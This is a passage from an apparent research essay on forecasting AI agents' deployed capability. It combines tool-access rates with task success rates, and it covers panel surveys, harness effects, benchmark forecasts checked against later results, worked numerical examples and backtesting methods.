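Access is 40% and success with full access is 75%. If the sandbox is a faithful copy, deployed capability is 36%. A perfect model would raise it only to 40%, whereas full access would raise it to 75%. Multiplying the access and success rates gives 30%, not 36%. The 6-point difference is the covariance of access and success, which can't be calculated from any combination of separate surveys and benchmarks.

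Surveying the same organisations in each round makes changes much easier to detect. Suppose about half of 400 firms let their agents enter bills. The margin of error for the change between two rounds would be about 7 percentage points if each round used a new sample of 400 firms, but about 3 points if both rounds used the same 400 and the correlation between their answers in the two rounds was 0.8.

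A panel, which follows the same users over time, also keeps newcomers from hiding a trend. In Claude Code, the longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that they shortened partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February. Without following the same users, it can't tell whether existing users became more cautious or more cautious people joined. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did follow individual Anthropic employees in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, and found that the same employee's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But people may also adopt new tools when their workload grows, so this doesn't prove that the tools caused the increase.

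The access half of the dataset could start cheaply because the Census Bureau already surveys the same firms every twelve weeks. A few extra questions would cover which systems a firm's agents can read, which they can change, and which the firm plans to connect in the next six months. The success half needs internal records and sandbox runs, so it would have to come from a much smaller group of firms. Researchers rather than firms should select the cases, or the panel will lose the most informative ones, as METR's trial did.

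Tasks need definitions that still apply after people change how they work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a set of interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A firm might stop receiving invoices by email and let its agent collect them from the supplier's system. The task "read the invoice in the mailbox and enter it" would then disappear, but researchers could still compare the old and new ways of working if the panel had defined the task as "pay the supplier the right amount on time".

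## Building and testing a combined forecast

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) came close to a combined forecast. That February, they predicted the scores of future AI agents twice, once for agents in a simple harness and once for agents in the best publicly available harnesses. The date they forecast for has passed, so we can now check both predictions.

### From release dates to test scores

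Their method has two steps. The first predicts a general score, z, from a model's release date, t. The second predicts a benchmark result, y, from that score:

z = c × t + d

y = σ(e × z + f)

The values of c, d, e and f come from past results. The function σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, so y stays between 0 and 1. The general score is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first step only to models that were the best of their time, and the second step to all models.

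They chose this method with a backtest, which uses older data to predict results that are already known. They split 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for leading models, in percentage points, on six benchmarks.

| Intermediate score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
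|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of other benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An extra step reduced the error in three cases and greatly increased it in the fourth. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second most accurate combination, release dates and Elo ratings, because nearly every leading model has a rating.

The backtest is weak support for a forecast about agents. Its six benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and none involves an agent. Some of its test periods also lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended a year or more ahead.

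Pimpale and colleagues fitted the second step twice for agents. The "low-elicitation" curve used 17 models in one simple harness with a command line, Python and a file editor. The "high-elicitation" curve added the best results from public leaderboards. The harness made a big difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62% in the best public one.

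### What happened by early 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, which can be compared with the forecasts for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best harness | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
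| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The best-harness forecast was 6 points too high for software repair and 16 points too low for cybersecurity. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts around December 2026. Agents did so about a year earlier, with a score of 1.13, although that score covers only five of the seven tasks.

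The simple-harness forecast of 54% for software repair was further off. In February 2026, the SWE-bench team ran current models in one plain harness, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8%, as Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. A harness of 100 lines of Python had already reached 65% in July 2025, according to SWE-bench.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate progress, because it ignored the new "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. Their harness also stopped each attempt after 50 messages, which may have held scores down. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, so what counts as a "simple harness" also changes over time.

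The gap between the two curves is a rough measure of the effect of an agent's surroundings. The forecast gap was 33 points, but the actual gap was about 4. Strong models largely no longer needed the elaborate harnesses, as the substitution formula predicts. By September 2026, some models scored higher without them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in a harness with only a command line and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in the command-line harness and 76.4% in Codex.

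The gap between harnesses remains on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models scored higher in Codex than in a plain harness, by 25 points for GPT-5, 15 for the small GPT-5.4 nano, and only 4 for GPT-5.4. A forecaster who added the same number of points for a good harness to every model would be wrong about most of them.

Two other forecasts also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in a survey of 421 people was a score of 88% by the end of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

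Flaws in the benchmark make these misses hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59%), such as tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that solved every other problem would score 84%, below all three forecasts. Yet Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% by September. Some of that score probably comes from memorization, since OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Forecasters need an outcome that will still measure the same thing on the date their forecast is for.

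The survey also suggests that use is harder to predict than test scores. Respondents came close on most benchmarks, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. Revenue doesn't measure deployed capability, though, because it also depends on prices and customer numbers.

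### Separate scores for models and harnesses

A single equation can replace the two curves. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model and each harness its own ability score and each task a difficulty score:

P(success) = σ(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)

They tested the equation on pairs of model and harness that were not in the data used to fit it, though each model and each harness appeared there in other pairs. Given one successful run and one failed run on SWE-bench Verified, the equation assigned the higher probability to the successful one 93% of the time. A baseline that used only each task's average success rate did so 85% of the time. Because the baseline left out both the model and the harness, the comparison doesn't show how much the harness score adds to a forecast based on models alone.

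Adding the two abilities worked slightly better than multiplying them (0.939 against 0.933 on the same measure). Ge and colleagues multiplied two ability scores inside σ, and every agent in the data had the tools its tasks required, so this result is not evidence against multiplying access by success.

The equation can't predict the performance of a model or harness that isn't in its data, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate the abilities first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* does this for models. It combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models have gained 0.55 units a year, similar to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend puts the best models at about 4.4 units by October 2028. A combined forecast has to be more accurate than forecasts like this one, which use only the model trend.

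### A worked forecast

Every figure for tasks and access in the following example is invented. It forecasts deployed capability, D, a year ahead with the product formula.

The forecast gives half the weight to office tasks that take a person one hour and half to software tasks that take a person 100 hours. Agents have the access they need for 20% of the office tasks and 90% of the software tasks.

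The time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, so it reaches 128 hours after a year. With the slope of 0.6, the success rate with full access rises from 91.7% to 98.5% on the office tasks and from 17.0% to 55.3% on the software tasks.

**Extend each access rate.** Access can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster should extend its odds, a / (1 − a), instead of the rate itself:

log(a / (1 − a)) = log(a₀ / (1 − a₀)) + k × t

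Here a₀ is the access rate at the start, t is the time in years and k sets the speed. Suppose office access rises from 20% to 50% in the first year. The odds rise from 1/4 to 1, so k is ln 4, or about 1.39. With the same k, access would reach 80% after two years and 94% after three, when a straight line would give 110%. Software access stays at 90% in this example.

**Combine the parts.** Each entry below is weight × access × success, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

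| | Office tasks | Software tasks | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.917 = 9.2% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.170 = 7.6% | 16.8% |
| Only the horizon rises | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.985 = 9.9% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.553 = 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Only office access rises | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.917 = 22.9% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.170 = 7.6% | 30.6% |
| Both rise | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.985 = 24.6% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.553 = 24.9% | 49.5% |

A forecast from the model trend alone would predict 34.7%. If office access rises as well, that is 15 points too low.

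The two changes together add 32.7 points, only one point more than the sum of their separate effects. They barely interact because access rises for tasks that the model could already do. Suppose the access rates are swapped, so that office access stays at 90% and software access rises from 20% to 50%. The longer horizon alone would add 6.9 points and the extra access alone 2.5, but both together would add 15.2. Adding separate forecasts of the two trends works badly when agents gain access to tasks that models are only just learning to do.

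The next table propagates the uncertainty by changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their values in the last row of the table above.

| Input | Range | D after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon | 196 to 89 days | 42% to 57% |
| Office access after a year | 30% to 70% | 40% to 59% |
| Slope of the success curve | 0.41 to 0.6 | 48% to 50% |
| Success on real tasks relative to test tasks, q | 0.5 to 1 | 25% to 50% |

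The last input matters most for the level of D, but a constant q doesn't affect proportional growth.

To allow for all of these at once, a forecaster can have a computer draw a value for each input thousands of times, calculate D each time, and report the range that contains, say, the middle 80% of the results. The draws shouldn't be independent if the inputs affect each other. D would range from 32% to 66% if fast progress in models always came with high office access and slow progress with low access, but only from 47% to 51% if the pairing were reversed.

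### When one trend drives the other

Better models probably speed up agents' access to tools. Agents now help write most new MCP servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 28% of all servers but 36% of all tools, so assisted servers offer about 45% more tools each than unassisted ones. Companies also have more reason to connect an agent that works well. Tools influence models too, because developers train models to use particular tools. Ge and colleagues warn that their separate scores for models and harnesses may stop working as more developers train the two together.

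A forecaster can add this feedback to the access curve:

log(a / (1 − a)) = log(a₀ / (1 − a₀)) + k × t + φ × n

Here n is the number of times the horizon has doubled since the start, and φ is the effect of each doubling on access.

Past data may not be enough to separate k from φ, because the horizon has doubled at a fairly steady rate. In the worked example, the log-odds of office access rise by 1.39 during a year with three doublings. Time alone could explain the whole rise (k = 1.39, φ = 0), and so could progress in models (k = 0, φ = 0.46). If progress then slows to one doubling a year, predicted access after the second year is 80% under the time explanation and 61% under the model-progress explanation.

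New models are released at distinct times, which may help to tell the two apart. If organisations connect many more systems in the months after a strong release than in the months before it, φ is probably above zero. The comparison should include organisations that kept the old model, since a developer may release new connectors at the same time as a new model.

### Limits and reversals

Some access rates will never reach 100%. Many firms may always refuse to let an agent release payments, for instance. To include a maximum access rate, m, the forecaster replaces a / (1 − a) with a / (m − a). In the worked example, access rises from 20% to 50% in the first year. If m is 70%, the curve reaches only 66% in the second year, compared with 80% without this limit, although both curves fit the first year's data equally well.

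Organisations can also take access away. Suppose that each month 4% of the cases without access gain it and 1% of those with access lose it. The access rate then settles where gains and losses balance, at 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If the monthly loss is 2%, it settles at 67%. The loss rate is hard to estimate from early data because few agents have any access to lose. At 10% access, gains add 3.6 points a month and losses remove only 0.1.

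A forecast should state the possibility of a sudden withdrawal of access separately, because it has little effect on the average. If there is a 10% chance that a security incident cuts office access back to 20% by the end of the year, the average forecast for D falls only from 49.5% to 48.0%, but if the incident happens, D is 34.7%.

Past growth in tools may also reflect the spread of a single standard, MCP. In the repository data from Chidambaram and colleagues, 49.5% of the projects date from January 2026 or later. This surge followed Anthropic's donation of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 and the January launch of MCP Apps, an extension of the protocol. The researchers don't claim that either event caused the surge. If the events did contribute, extrapolating a curve fitted to those months would mean assuming that similar events will keep happening.

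Some of the growth may also have given agents no new access, because a new MCP server can replace a connection they already had. (Developers seem to have converted few existing repositories into MCP servers, since only 384 of the repositories are older than the protocol.) A forecast should therefore take its access rates from the panel described earlier, not from tool counts.

### A fair test against the model trend

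The combined forecast should have to beat the best simple alternatives. One follows the model trend but holds the access rate for each type of task at its last measured value, which gives 34.7% in the worked example. Another extends past values of D directly, without separate curves for access and competence. A baseline that uses only averages would be too easy to beat. In the example, the average test score rises from 54% to 77%, and raising D by the same proportion would predict only 24%.

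The test data should come from later dates than the data used to build the forecast. Random splits make prediction look easier than it is. The equation from Ge and colleagues ranked 93% of pairs of runs correctly when the tasks were in its fitting data, but only 67% to 74% on two benchmarks outside that data, depending on the benchmark and the method of estimating difficulty. Accuracy would drop similarly in a forecast for new tasks in new organisations.

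Extra parameters can also add very little. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, predicted the scores of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. A forecast with four parameters, based on the model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out scores, and one with 20 parameters explained 37.3%. The results varied far more between held-out portions of the data, with a standard deviation of 17 points, than the 1.3 points separating the two forecasts.

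Kim and colleagues also report AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower values are better. They describe the 20-parameter version as the best by this measure, but the ten-parameter version has the lowest value. They didn't report a version with model capability alone in the same comparison, so the results don't show how much the number of tools helped.

A combined forecast can easily have too many parameters. With 20 types of task, a starting rate and a growth rate for each access curve make 40 parameters, and adding a separate maximum for each curve makes 60. Four rounds of a panel would provide only 80 access rates for estimating them. Using a single growth rate for all the tasks would reduce the 40 parameters to 21, and the forecaster could give a task its own growth rate only if that improves predictions for later rounds.

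The size of the panel limits how small an improvement the test can detect. If researchers check 400 independent cases and agents complete about half, the margin of error is about 5 points, which is small enough to tell 49.5% from 34.7%. If office access rose only from 20% to 25%, the two forecasts would differ by 2.5 points, too little for the test to distinguish which was better. Cases from the same firm resemble each other, so the real margin would be wider.

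One correct forecast would still be weak evidence, because every task in a given year depends on the same progress in models. Errors can also cancel out, for example if the forecast overestimates access and underestimates success. Researchers should therefore score the access rates, the success rates and D separately, over several forecast dates. A panel run every three months could supply four rounds for fitting in 2027 and four for testing in 2028. It would need to include tasks that today's agents nearly always fail, or scores could reach a ceiling before the test ends, as they did on METR's task set.
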